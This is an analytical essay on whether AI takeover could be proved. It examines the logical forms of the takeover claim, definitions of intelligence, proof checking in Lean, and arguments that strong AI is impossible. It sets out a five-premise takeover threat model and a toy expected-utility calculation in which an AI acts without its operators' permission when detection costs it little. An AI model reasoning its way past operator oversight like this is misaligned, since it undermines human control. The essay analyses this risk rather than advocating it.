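# Can it be proved that a strong AI would take over the world? Definitions, theorems and the limits of formal argument about intelligence and agency

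## What a proof of AI takeover would have to show

AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which AI systems gain control over the future and humans cannot take it back. The idea is older than the phrase "artificial intelligence". In about 1951, the mathematician Alan Turing wrote a talk called *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* for the BBC radio programme *The '51 Society*. He imagined thinking machines that would not die and could grow cleverer by talking to one another, and said, "At some stage therefore we should have to expect the machines to take control." *Irony with a Point* (Gonçalves, 2023) quotes the passage and notes that Turing had in mind the intellectual who fears losing a job to the machine.

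The word "therefore" makes this an argument, with two premises and a conclusion. The conclusion doesn't follow deductively, because machines that live for ever and sharpen each other's wits might never try to take control, or might try and fail. This is not a serious objection to Turing's remark, since he only said what we should expect. But people have since argued for stronger conclusions: that a sufficiently capable AI must seize control, that nobody could control one, or, on the opposing side, that no such machine can ever exist. Some of them offer what they call proofs, which have to meet a stricter standard than a claim about what to expect.

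Strong AI here means an AI at least as capable as humans across most tasks. In an older sense, which the philosopher John Searle introduced in 1980, it is the thesis that a suitably programmed computer really has a mind. The two senses differ because a machine could outperform every human engineer without understanding anything. Searle thought that computers understand nothing, and he also argued that they have no motives to turn on anyone. The term refers to capability unless Searle's name is attached.

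### Four claims that sound alike

"Strong AI would take over" can mean at least four things. Here, S(x) means "x is a strong AI" and T(x) means "x takes over once it is running".

- Some possible strong AI would take over: ∃x (S(x) ∧ T(x)).
- Every strong AI would: ∀x (S(x) → T(x)).
- Most would: μ(T given S) > ½, where μ is some way of weighting the possible systems.
- The one we build will: T(a), where a is that particular system.

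A single consistent example, even an imaginary one, is enough to prove the first claim, that takeover is possible. The example could be a machine far more capable than all human institutions combined, with a plan for seizing control, in a world where nobody is on guard. This is useful against the view that takeover is impossible in principle, but it doesn't show how likely takeover is.

The second claim must follow from the definition of strong AI, so one counterexample disproves it. Suppose a system matches humans at most tasks, and a company runs it on a sealed computer, has it answer exam questions for an hour, and then deletes it. The system satisfies the definition but does not take over the world. The universal claim is therefore false if read literally, and its defenders have to narrow it, for example to every strong AI that pursues long-range goals, acts in the open world, and meets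 no equal. They may well have meant this all along, but somebody must then show that each added condition holds for a real system. The same example counts against the claim that nobody can control any strong AI, which is also universal.

There are infinitely many possible AIs, and what counts as "most" of an infinite collection depends on how its members are counted. For example, in the usual order, nine in ten whole numbers are not multiples of ten. But if the whole numbers are listed with nine multiples of ten followed by one other number, over and over, each number still appears exactly once, and nine in ten along the list are multiples of ten. A claim about most AIs therefore has no content until its author chooses a weighting and defends it. The best-known theorems on power-seeking are claims of this kind.

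Only the fourth claim is about our future, and it depends on facts about how developers train the system, what they connect it to and who is watching. The third claim supports it only with the extra premise that the developers' choice resembles a random draw under the chosen weighting. Developers do not draw at random. Almost every string of characters fails to be a working program, yet software companies ship working programs. No theorem about "most" shows whether developers can select for motives as well as they select for working code. Refuting the second claim with the exam machine does not refute the fourth, because the system that people actually build may run for years with access to the internet.

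### The parts of a proof about the world

A proof in pure mathematics needs definitions, axioms that it takes for granted, and a derivation that leads from them to the theorem by steps that cannot turn truth into falsehood. A proof about the world also needs a bridge premise, the claim that the mathematical model matches what it describes. For example, Euclid's axioms imply that the angles of a triangle add up to 180 degrees. A surveyor who applies this to three mountain tops joined by beams of light assumes that light travels along Euclid's straight lines. This is a very good approximation across a mountain range, but it is measurably off near a star because gravity bends light. Checking Euclid's derivation would not reveal that error.

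Proofs about AI behaviour mostly take their model from decision theory and from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from scores. A *policy* is a rule that says what an agent does in each situation. A thermostat has a very short one. A *reward function* R assigns a number to each state of the agent's world, and the agent's score is the total over time, often with later rewards shrunk by a factor γ between 0 and 1 at each step: R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + … A *utility function* U ranks outcomes by numbers, higher for better. Where the outcome of an action is uncertain, its *expected utility* is the average of the utilities, with each one weighted by its probability:

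EU(action) = Σ P(outcome given action) × U(outcome)

An *expected utility maximiser* picks the option for which this average is highest.

Suppose an expected utility maximiser can ask its operators for permission, which gives a certain utility of 6, or act alone, which gives 10 if the operators don't catch it (80% probability) and −20 if they do (20%). Acting alone has an expected utility of 8 − 4 = 4, so the agent asks. If the −20 is changed to 0, acting alone has an expected utility of 8, so the agent acts alone. It maximises expected utility in both cases. A proof that it will defy its operators therefore has to specify the utilities and probabilities, or show that the result holds over a wide range of them.

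The proof must then connect its model to a real AI. The model contains only a list of options and a table of numbers, not the network of billions of parameters that a company has trained and put to work. The claim that this network chooses among its options roughly as the maximiser does, with roughly the kind of utilities the theorem assumes, is about a physical object. It can therefore be supported only by studying such objects or the process that produces them.

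### What uncertain premises can guarantee

Here is a takeover argument with the bridge written in:

1. People will build a strong AI.
2. It will choose its actions much as an expected utility maximiser does.
3. Its utilities will favour gaining control over leaving humans in charge.
4. If it tries to gain control, it will succeed.
5. Once it has control, humans will be unable to take it back.

The argument concludes that there will be an AI takeover. We grant that it is valid, meaning that the premises cannot all be true while the conclusion is false, although strictly premise 3 should also say that the AI gets an option to try. If someone finds each premise very plausible, how confident should they be in the conclusion?

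The conclusion holds whenever all five premises hold, so it is at least as probable as all five being true together. If the premises are independent and each has a probability of 90%, all five hold with probability 0.9⁵, so the conclusion has a probability of at least about 59%. For that minimum to reach 95%, each premise would need a probability of about 99%.

Independence is a simplifying assumption and probably false here, since whatever makes premise 4 likely may also make premise 5 likely. Without it, if five premises each have a 90% probability, the probability that all five are true can be anywhere from 50%, if no two are ever false together, to 90%, if they are always all true or all false. The usual solution is to estimate the probability of each premise assuming the earlier ones are true. The product of these probabilities is exactly the probability that all five are true, even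 if the premises are dependent.

The 59% is a lower bound on the chance of takeover, because takeover could also happen in ways that the five premises leave out, such as a government handing over control on purpose. People who doubt the danger sometimes give each premise a probability of 50%, multiply to get about 3%, and report that as the risk. That 3% is also only a lower bound. An upper bound would require a different argument that covers every route to takeover.

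A computer can check the derivation and remove nearly all doubt about it, but this does not reduce doubt about the premises. Adding a premise to fill a gap makes the argument valid, but unless the new premise is certain, it also lowers the minimum probability that the argument guarantees for its conclusion.

### Exact words for vague ones

Putting 90% on premise 5 presupposes that "control" and "unable to take it back" have definite meanings, which they don't quite have in ordinary speech. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap called the process of making such concepts exact "explication". In the 1950 definition that De Benedetto (2023) quotes, explication transforms "an inexact, prescientific concept", the explicandum, into a new exact one, the explicatum. The explicandum cannot be stated exactly, but Carnap asked that one first make it as clear as possible with informal explanations and examples.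 Brun (2016) describes the procedure as re-engineering a concept to advance a theory, and mentions the mineralogists who follow Mohs. On Mohs's scale, one mineral is harder than another if it scratches the other. This definition drops much of what people mean by "hard" but keeps a part that anyone can test.

Carnap said that the new concept should be similar to the old one, exact, fruitful (it should help people to state general laws or prove theorems) and simple. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Rudolf Carnap*, fruitfulness is a matter of degree, and simplicity only decides between candidates that do equally well on everything else. The new concept may also depart somewhat from the old one. In Carnap's own example, zoologists replaced the everyday concept of fish, which once included whales, with a narrower one about which there is far more to say. Carnap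 also allowed that some psychological concepts may have no adequate numerical version, so that a ranking or a classification is the best one can get. This could be true of intelligence.

The criteria conflict when applied to takeover. Suppose we say that AI systems have taken over when no plan open to humans has more than a 1% chance of switching them off. Given a model of the plans and their chances of success, one could prove theorems about takeover in this sense. But a computer worm that has copied itself onto millions of machines might meet the definition without determining how the future goes. We could require that the systems also determine how the future goes, but then we would have to specify which features of the future and to what degree. The definition also excludes a case that many people would want to include, in which humans could switch the systems off but never will because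 hospitals and power grids depend on them. Two careful people can disagree about whether that is a takeover without either making a logical mistake.

An explication is adequate or inadequate for a purpose, rather than true or false as a theorem is, so a critic can accept every line of a takeover proof and still reject its relevance. The explication is also the easiest place to cheat. If a strong AI is defined as one that wants control and is able to get it, the theorem follows in a line, but it no longer concerns the systems people were worried about.

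### What a proof checker leaves open

Mathematicians had to think hard about this in 2026, because machines began to produce proofs too long for anyone to read. Many of these proofs are written in Lean, a formal language for definitions, statements and proofs. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) explains that a small trusted program called the kernel checks the steps mechanically. This establishes that the proof proves the formal statement, but not that the formal statement matches the theorem in the accompanying paper.

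Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning the Lean language, gives a two-line example. The code defines a statement called Fermat's Last Theorem: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n at least 3, aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ. Lean accepts the statement as well formed, but it is false, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. An expert sees this mistake at once. However, the definitions behind a statement can run to thousands of lines. When the company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry, the theorem's statement depended on about 5,600 lines of definitions. The post's author had met nobody who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the exceptional cases on the list.

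The mismatch can also be obvious. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts, and 290 of the results came with Lean code. According to Xena, the code for about 38 of those does not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had never said that it did. In one paper, on a conjecture in algebra open since 1960, the code covers a corollary instead of the main theorem.

Checking is still useful. OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts over a sign error, and none of them had Lean code. In *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\* = RE*, Lu, Deng and colleagues (2026) had AI agents formalise a central result of quantum complexity theory in 63 days and 126,367 lines, and along the way corrected side conditions and error bounds in the published proof. They also designed their system to guard against what they call statement drift. A checker removes errors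 of derivation, but somebody still has to compare the statement with its intended meaning.

Even a careful official statement of a problem can leave room for dispute. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and the Clay Mathematics Institute's prize problem asks, roughly, whether smooth solutions can break down. In September 2026 OpenAI proved that a fluid initially at rest, under a suitable smooth external force, can reach unbounded speed in finite time while its total energy stays bounded. This establishes alternative (C) of the official problem description. Liu objects that the version without a force is the interesting one and that experts expected the forced version to be much easier. Liu also reports a dispute over whether OpenAI's formal statement captures the informal one. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description, told Quanta Magazine he was "thrilled that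 the problem was solved". In November Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge posted a proof for the unforced equations as well.

### Two problems with exact statements

P versus NP is the question of whether two classes of yes-or-no problems are the same. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in a number of steps bounded by a polynomial in the length of the input, such as n² or n³. NP is the class in which a computer can check a proposed proof of a "yes" answer that quickly. The question was still open in December 2026, according to Quanta Magazine. But every term in it reduces to the definition of a Turing machine, an idealised computer that Turing described in 1936, so it is clear what would count as a proof even though nobody knows how to find one.

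Quantum Yang–Mills theory had the opposite trouble. It describes three of the four fundamental forces, and physicists had used it with great success for decades through approximations and simulations. But in *Quantum Yang–Mills Theory*, the official statement of another Clay prize problem, Jaffe and Witten admitted that nobody had yet precisely defined a quantum gauge theory, the wider family to which Yang–Mills belongs, in four dimensions. Lars Gårding and Arthur Wightman had formulated axioms for quantum field theories in general. Among other things, a theory must respect the symmetries of special relativity, have no negative energies, have essentially one vacuum state, and keep fields independent of each other in regions too far apart for light to connect. To count as Yang–Mills, it must also contain the right kinds of field and agree at short distances with the physicists' calculations.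 Jaffe and Witten asked for a proof that such a theory exists and that it has a "mass gap", a positive minimum energy for anything other than the vacuum.

OpenAI announced a proof of the existence half of the Yang-Mills problem in late October 2026. In *Yang-Mills Exists* (2026), the physicist who writes 4 gravitons says they had not expected this problem to be next. From outside, the field had seemed so full of rival assumptions and objections that half the work would be persuading people that any one approach was adequate. That worry had some basis, since even axiom systems that look equivalent differ. In *Formalization of QFT?*, Woit asks why one project to formalise the simplest field theory chose the axioms of James Glimm and Arthur Jaffe over the different, original ones of Konrad Osterwalder and Robert Schrader.

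A committee of five physicists and mathematicians, including Jaffe, examined the submission. *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026) reported that by early November the committee was comparing the Lean definitions with the standard ones. At the end of the month, Douglas and colleagues wrote that a computer settles whether the formal proof is valid, and that the hard question is "whether the theorem proved is the one announced". The formal theorem was at first slightly too weak to establish that the theory constructed was Yang–Mills theory. The committee wrote stronger tests, and the submission passed them. It could write them because physicists and mathematicians already agreed on most of what a quantum field theory has to be. When Jaffe and Witten wrote, Wightman and others had been asking for about fifty years whether such theories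 exist.

Finding a proof is much less of a bottleneck than it used to be. In November 2026, as Liu reports, Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of the prime numbers. Alpöge had worked with Anthropic's model Claude and released the proof as a Lean formalisation, reportedly of about 17 million lines. If someone could state the takeover claim as exactly as P versus NP, AI systems could start trying to prove it immediately, though they might not succeed, since P versus NP itself is still unsolved. But there is no exact statement that everyone who disagrees about takeover would accept as the claim in dispute. AI may well help to draft one, but someone would still have to check that the draft matches what people meant, as the Yang–Mills committee did for OpenAI's theorem, and takeover has no equivalent of the Gårding–Wightman axioms to check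 it against. The first gap is in the definition of strong AI, which rests on the word "capable".

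## Intelligence: exact definitions, and attempts to prove that machines cannot have it

Psychologists score human intelligence by comparison. An IQ of 100 is by definition the average of a population, which makes the scale a poor fit for machines, whose population changes with every product launch. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, wanted an absolute scale. They collected informal definitions by experts and condensed them into one: intelligence is the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Then they turned each part of that phrase into mathematics:

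Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every computable environment μ

Here π is the agent, or more exactly its policy. At each step, the environment sends an observation and a reward, and the agent responds with an action. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, the agent guesses how many heads will come up in two coin tosses, and wins a dollar if it is right. With fair coins, the best policy is to guess "one" every time. If the coins are biased, an intelligent agent will notice after a while and change its guess. Chess, exams and running a business all fit the same format.

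V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in environment μ. Legg and Hutter allow only environments whose total reward never exceeds 1, so that no environment dominates the sum just because its rewards are larger. "Computable" means that a program could calculate the probability of each observation and reward. Coin tosses qualify because their probabilities are computable, even though their outcomes are random. Legg and Hutter point out that no known law of physics is incomputable in this sense.

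K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment. A short program that loops and prints 0 can produce a string of a trillion zeros, while a typical random string has no program much shorter than itself. Each extra bit of K halves an environment's weight in the sum. The weights can't all be equal, because infinitely many equal positive weights would have an infinite total. Legg and Hutter give simple environments more weight because of Occam's razor, the rule of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. For example, most people continue 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 gives the same four numbers for k = 1 to 4 and then gives 58.

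The measure ranks several example agents sensibly. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue scores very low, because it excels in one fairly complex environment and fails in almost all others. A crude program that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward scores higher. The highest score goes to AIXI, a theoretical agent Hutter had defined earlier. AIXI considers every computable environment that fits its history, weights each one by 2^(−K), and picks the action with the highest expected reward. The reward always comes from outside the agent, so Υ measures how well an agent pursues a goal that somebody has supplied, but not which goal a real system would have.

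No program can calculate Υ exactly, because none can calculate K. Suppose one could calculate K. Then a slightly longer program could go through all strings in order, compute K for each, and print the first string for which K exceeds a million bits. This program might be only a few thousand bits long, yet it would print a string that no program shorter than a million bits can print, which is a contradiction. One can still find upper limits on K by running all short programs and seeing what they print. But some of them run forever, and no general method can tell whether a program will ever stop (the halting problem), so one never knows whether a shorter description will still turn up. Legg and Veness (2011) admit in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* that this makes it hard to build a practical test. Legg and Hutter argue that a definition and a test are different things.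 Mathematicians also have an exact definition of a random sequence, and no finite set of checks can confirm that a sequence meets it.

### Changing the weights

A worse problem than computability is that the length of the shortest program depends on the programming language, or more formally on the reference machine, a universal computer that runs the programs. The choice hardly matters for K itself. If one machine can imitate another using a q-bit program, switching to the imitating machine lengthens no description by more than q bits. But K is in an exponent in the formula for Υ, so a difference of q bits there becomes a factor of 2^q.

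Suppose there are only two environments, a maze and a card game. Agent A earns 0.9 in the maze and 0.2 in the card game, and agent B earns 0.3 and 0.8. On the first reference machine the maze takes 2 bits to describe and the card game 4, so their weights are 1/4 and 1/16. The second machine has handy built-in commands for cards, and the lengths are the other way round. (Real programs are much longer, but only the difference matters for the ranking.)

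| | Reward in maze | Reward in card game | Υ on machine 1 | Υ on machine 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.238 | 0.106 |
| Agent B | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.125 | 0.219 |

A is nearly twice as intelligent as B on the first machine, and B is about twice as intelligent as A on the second, though neither agent's behavior changes. Legg and Hutter knew that rankings could change like this, but expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents as long as the reference machine was simple.

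Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that without some such restriction the effect has practically no limit. They define a universal prior as any set of weights that gives every one of these environments a weight above zero and adds up to at most 1. Suppose AIXI, built with any universal prior, chooses "left" as its first action. In another environment, "left" leads to a reward of 0 for ever, and any other first action leads to the maximum reward for ever. If this environment gets a weight of 0.999 and all the other weights shrink to fit into the remaining 0.001, the result is still a universal prior. Under the new prior, this same AIXI scores at most 0.001, while any agent that starts with something other than "left" scores at least 0.999.

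Leike and Hutter also showed that a badly chosen prior can make AIXI itself perform badly. For any computable policy, AIXI can be given a prior that puts great weight on an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows the policy but gives no reward after the first deviation. They call this a dogmatic prior. AIXI will then follow the policy as long as it expects more than some tiny reward from it, and it never learns that deviating would not end its rewards, because it would have to deviate to find out. If the policy is terrible, AIXI's intelligence by the original weights can be made arbitrarily close to the minimum. Conversely, for any computable policy, even doing nothing, there is a universal prior that ranks it arbitrarily close to the top.

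These priors are contrived, and Leike and Hutter say that the machines behind them should count as unnatural, but "natural" is hard to define. One could require that the chosen machine and some standard machine can imitate each other with short programs. But someone still has to choose the standard machine, and the requirement is weaker than it sounds. For example, a machine with a dogmatic prior whose threshold is a reward of 0.001 needs only about ten extra bits to imitate the ordinary one. In 2010 Markus Müller tried to identify natural machines by how easily they simulate one another, and found that the distribution he was looking for does not exist. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) notes that adding deliberate exploration to AIXI helps, but this changes the agent and not the measure of intelligence. Others reject the weighting itself. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective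 on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) agrees with linking intelligence to performance in many environments, but does not accept Occam's razor as a reason for these particular weights.

Under some universal priors, an agent that does nothing has a nearly maximal Υ. The claim that every agent with a nearly maximal Υ will seize control is therefore false unless it is restricted to a particular reference machine, or a class of them. Anyone who makes the restricted claim must then defend that choice as a description of our world. Claims about "most AIs" had the same problem, because the answer depended on how one counts.

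### No free lunch

Some people have concluded from the no free lunch theorems that general intelligence is impossible for any system. In the simplest version, a program sees the first three bits of a four-bit string and has to guess the last one. If all sixteen strings are equally likely, the bit after 000 is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the same is true for every other beginning. Every method of guessing is therefore right half the time on average, including always betting against the pattern. *Statistical Learning Theory* (2008) gives the general form for programs that learn to sort things into classes. Averaged over all possible probability distributions, with each one equally likely, they all make the same number of errors on new cases.

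The no-free-lunch result depends entirely on weighting all functions equally. For optimisation, the task of finding the highest value of an unknown function, Igel and Toussaint's *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization* gives the exact condition for a finite set of functions. All search methods perform equally well on average if and only if every function in the set is equally likely and the set is closed under permutation, meaning that shuffling any function's values among the inputs gives another function in the set. Maps of mountain ranges do not form such a set, because shuffling the altitudes of the Alps point by point produces noise. This is why walking uphill is a decent way to find a summit in the Alps but useless in the noise. Igel and Toussaint report that problems people meet in practice are unlikely to satisfy the condition. *Free Lunch for Optimisation under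 the Universal Distribution* (2016) adds that equal weights on all functions put the vast majority of the weight on nearly random ones.

Bruce Edmonds used a no free lunch theorem to argue against the idea of universal intelligence. Legg and Hutter correctly answered that the theorem doesn't apply, because their measure doesn't weight all environments equally. The theorems also aren't specific to machines, so if they ruled out general intelligence in software, they would rule it out in people as well.

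### Skill per unit of experience

Under Legg and Hutter's definition, it does not matter how an agent gets its reward, so even a gigantic table listing the right response to every situation would count as intelligent. The AI researcher François Chollet proposed a definition in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that treats such a table very differently, because it defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. The definition takes account of how wide a range of tasks the system can learn, how far they differ from anything it has met, what it knew at the start, and how much experience it needed. Someone who becomes a decent chess player after fifty games is more intelligent, in this sense, than a program that reaches the same level after fifty million. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) approves of the definition but doubts that the broad everyday notion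 of intelligence reduces to it. In Carnap's terms, it is an explication that gives up some similarity to the everyday notion in exchange for testability.

Chollet's ARC-AGI tests put the idea into practice. In the first two versions, each puzzle shows a few small coloured grids before and after a change, and the solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The third version, from March 2026, consists of small games without instructions, in which the player must discover both the rules and the goal. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) measures intelligence by action efficiency, the number of moves a player needs to solve an unfamiliar game. A system beats the test when it is at least as efficient as humans, on average, in private games it has never seen.

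| Test | Earlier result | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 | 24% for the best entry in the 2025 competition | 95.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra |
| ARC-AGI-3 | 0.26% for frontier AI in March 2026 | 100% for GPT-6.2 Astra, in a setup adapted to OpenAI's models |

Humans can solve all of these tasks. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that at least two untrained members of the public solved each ARC-AGI-2 puzzle. The starting figures for ARC-AGI-3 come from ARC Prize (2026), the foundation that runs the tests, and the scores for late 2026 come from its table of results. The gains extend beyond the biggest companies' models. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four teams passed 85% on ARC-AGI-2 in the 2026 competition, whose results came out on December 4.

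Scores on the third test depend heavily on the setup. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, that slightly older model scored 62.7% in September when it could carry forward only the notes it chose to write down, and 99.9% when OpenAI's own software preserved its hidden reasoning between moves. With that software and at maximum effort, it needed fewer moves than the median human player on 96% of the levels. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than machines even after machines could finish the games, but now says that Astra has surpassed human parity on this measure.

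Whether these models are more intelligent than people in Chollet's sense depends on what counts as experience and which resource is measured. Moves in the game count towards the score, but the enormous amount of text a model was trained on does not, and neither do a human player's childhood and evolutionary history. The 99.9% run cost nearly $19,000, while ARC Prize puts the electricity equivalent of a human brain at less than a tenth of a cent per game. *ARC-AGI-3* calls its single measure an opinionated decision, and that decision has much the same role as the choice of reference machine in Legg and Hutter's definition.

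ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is an artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as a system that can acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human. The games are closed worlds in which the same move always has the same effect. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) had already objected that such a benchmark may measure aptitude for one class of puzzle. That is a fair objection to treating a score of 100% as proof of general intelligence, but it is harder to use as an argument against machine intelligence, because until recently people cited low scores on the same puzzles as evidence that machines could not learn anything new.

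### Gödel's theorem

The first premise of the takeover argument is that people will build a strong AI, so a proof that strong AI is impossible would end the argument.

The oldest well-known attempt starts from a theorem that Kurt Gödel published in 1931. A formal system is a set of axioms and rules whose proofs a computer can check, and it is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. Gödel showed that any consistent formal system F that includes basic arithmetic leaves some true statement of arithmetic unproved. He constructed a statement G that is true exactly when F does not prove it. If F proved G, F could also prove that this proof exists. That would amount to proving that G is false, so F would be inconsistent. So if F is consistent, it does not prove G, and G is true.

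The philosopher J. R. Lucas argued in 1961 that this refutes the idea that the mind is a machine. The physicist Roger Penrose developed the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). Leaving out refinements, it goes like this:

1. Suppose a machine could do everything that a human mathematician's mind can do. Then the arithmetical statements that the mathematician can establish are exactly those provable in some formal system F.
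2. The mathematician can establish that F is consistent.
3. By Gödel's reasoning, the mathematician can therefore establish G.
4. But if F is consistent, F does not prove G.

The mathematician has now established something that F cannot prove, which contradicts the supposition, so there is no such machine.

The conclusion depends on premise 2. Gödel's reasoning establishes only the conditional "if F is consistent, then G", which F can also prove. To conclude G, we have to know that F is consistent. The philosopher Hilary Putnam made this objection in 1960, before Lucas had published. We have good reasons to trust the consistency of ordinary arithmetic, but F is supposed to capture everything a mathematician could ever establish. Nobody has written that system down, and it might be far too long to read. Experts are also unreliable judges of consistency. Gottlob Frege spent years on a set of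 axioms for arithmetic, and in 1902 Bertrand Russell found a contradiction in them.

Lucas replied that human error is not inconsistency in the logician's sense, because people who run into a contradiction take something back, whereas an inconsistent formal system proves every statement. Penrose said the argument is about what mathematicians can establish in principle once they have corrected their mistakes. He added that someone who believed "I am F" would also have to believe that F proves only truths, and would then have to accept G. This shows that if you are F and prove only truths, you cannot establish with mathematical certainty that you are F, but you could still be F. In a 1951 lecture, Gödel drew the more cautious conclusion that either the human mind surpasses every finite machine or there are questions about whole-number equations that the mind can never settle.

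Even if the argument worked, it would show only that for each machine there is some statement of arithmetic that a human could establish and the machine could not. A strong AI only has to match humans at most tasks, and it could do so while being unable to establish a statement that nobody has any use for. Legg and Hutter say that if someone proved an upper limit on Υ for machines we could feasibly build, and humans scored above it, then humans would have some incomputable ingredient that makes a practical difference. That result would be more damaging, but they knew of no such limit.

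AI systems have done some of their most impressive work in mathematics, where Lucas and Penrose located the human advantage. The formal proof of the Riemann hypothesis and the proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory exists do not refute their argument, since a proof in Lean stays within a formal system and the argument is about statements outside it. But machines evidently settled problems that had defeated mathematicians for decades without any ability that Gödel's theorem may rule out for them.

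### Complex systems

Jobst Landgrebe and the philosopher Barry Smith think that strong AI is impossible for a different reason. They made the case in a book, *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, and have now defended it against critics. Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, argue roughly as follows:

1. Human intelligence is the product of a complex system, the human organism in its natural and social surroundings. Such a system evolves, is never in equilibrium, depends on context, and has no fixed set of possible states.
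2. Mathematics can model complex systems only partially, approximately and for limited purposes.
3. Computers can only carry out mathematical models.
4. To reproduce intelligent behaviour, a machine would need an adequate model of the whole system that generates it.

They conclude that no machine will ever achieve general intelligence. Both are strict materialists, so their argument does not rely on anything supernatural. They argue only that we cannot obtain a model of the brain's workings, and do not claim that those workings would be uncomputable if we knew them.

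Their formal case rests on ergodicity. A process is ergodic, roughly, if watching one case for a long time gives the same average as looking at many cases at once. They borrow a non-ergodic example from the physicist Ole Peters. In each round of a gamble, your wealth is multiplied by 1.5 or by 0.6 with equal probability. Averaged over all players, wealth grows by 5% a round, so a stake of $100 becomes about $13,000 after 100 rounds. But a player who wins and loses equally often has only about 52 cents left, because each win and loss together multiply wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9. The average across players is therefore a bad guide to what will happen to any one of them. They argue that a similar mistake is built into machine learning, because its guarantees assume that the cases a system meets in use come from the same distribution as its training data, which is not true in a non-ergodic world.

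The gamble also shows that non-ergodicity alone is not an obstacle. A short program can work out that you should stake only a quarter of your wealth each time. A win then multiplies your wealth by 1.125 and a loss by 0.9, and the player with equal wins and losses ends up with about $186. Landgrebe and Smith accept that the example is regular but deny that it generalises to real complex systems. Their argument then depends on complexity, for which they give a list of properties, rather than on ergodicity, which has an exact definition. Also, losing the guarantee that a system will work does not guarantee that it will fail, and human beings have no guarantee that they will succeed either.

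The conclusion depends mainly on the fourth premise. Chess programs beat every grandmaster without containing a model of any grandmaster's brain, so at least some intelligent behaviour doesn't require one. Landgrebe and Smith defend the premise by arguing that a partial disturbance of the brain, as in illness or intoxication, is enough to damage behaviour. This shows that human intelligence depends on the whole human brain, but not that everything which performs as well must work the same way. They also say that all organisms and all of inanimate nature are complex systems, which makes the premise even harder to defend, because engineers deal with inanimate nature quite successfully using partial models.

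Landgrebe and Smith are more convincing against other people's proofs that strong AI is possible. One such proof relies on a theorem that neural networks can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region as closely as desired. They reply that the theorem shows that a suitable network exists, but not that training will find it, and that it presupposes a fixed function to approximate. Another proof rests on the premises that the brain is a physical system and that a universal quantum computer can simulate any physical system. They reply that the simulation would need the exact starting state of some 10²⁶ particles, which nobody can measure. Both replies seem right, but they show only that these proofs fail, not that strong AI is impossible.

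Landgrebe and Smith distrust the evidence of what machines can already do, with some reason. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting results on SWE-bench Verified, a popular programming benchmark, after auditing 138 tasks that a strong model had not solved consistently and finding material flaws in 59.4% of them. Several companies' models could also reproduce some of the solutions from memory. Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge that a flawed benchmark doesn't show that machines lack the ability it was meant to measure. But they also predict that tests with fresh, held-out material will show that machines cannot cope with sequences missing from their training data. The private games of ARC-AGI-3 are such material, and the best score rose from 0.26% to 99.9% in half a year. Landgrebe and Smith could reply that these games are too orderly to count as non-ergodic. It is harder to see what they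 could say about proofs of open problems, which cannot have been in anyone's training data.

### A theorem about learning from human behaviour

Only one of the three attempts contains a new theorem about AI. *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024) accepts that human thinking is a form of computation, so a machine could in principle do it. But the paper claims to prove that building such a machine by learning from data is infeasible.

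They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who enjoys ideal conditions. Dr. Ingenia can draw as many examples as she likes from a distribution D of pairs (s, b), in which s is a situation and b is something a human might do in it. The data contain no errors, and she can use any method of machine learning, including methods that nobody has invented yet. Her task is to find a program A, no longer than some limit, whose behaviour is at least slightly human-like:

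Pr[A(s) is a behaviour that humans might show in s] ≥ chance + ε(n)

Here n is the size of the description of a situation, and "chance" is the probability that a behaviour picked at random would fit. The margin ε(n) may shrink as situations become larger, though no faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of n. She also doesn't have to succeed every time. The theorem is striking because these requirements are so weak. It states that the task, called AI-by-Learning, is NP-hard, meaning that a fast method for it would yield fast methods for every problem in NP. Hardly any expert believes that such methods exist.

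The proof is a reduction, which shows that anyone who could do Dr. Ingenia's task could also do another task already known to be hard. In that task, you can draw pairs (x, y), where x is a string of bits and y is a single bit. You are guaranteed that either a short, efficient program predicts y from x perfectly, or no short program does noticeably better than tossing a coin, and you have to say which. A fast method for AI-by-Learning would make this easy, because you could feed it the pairs and check whether the program it produces beats chance.

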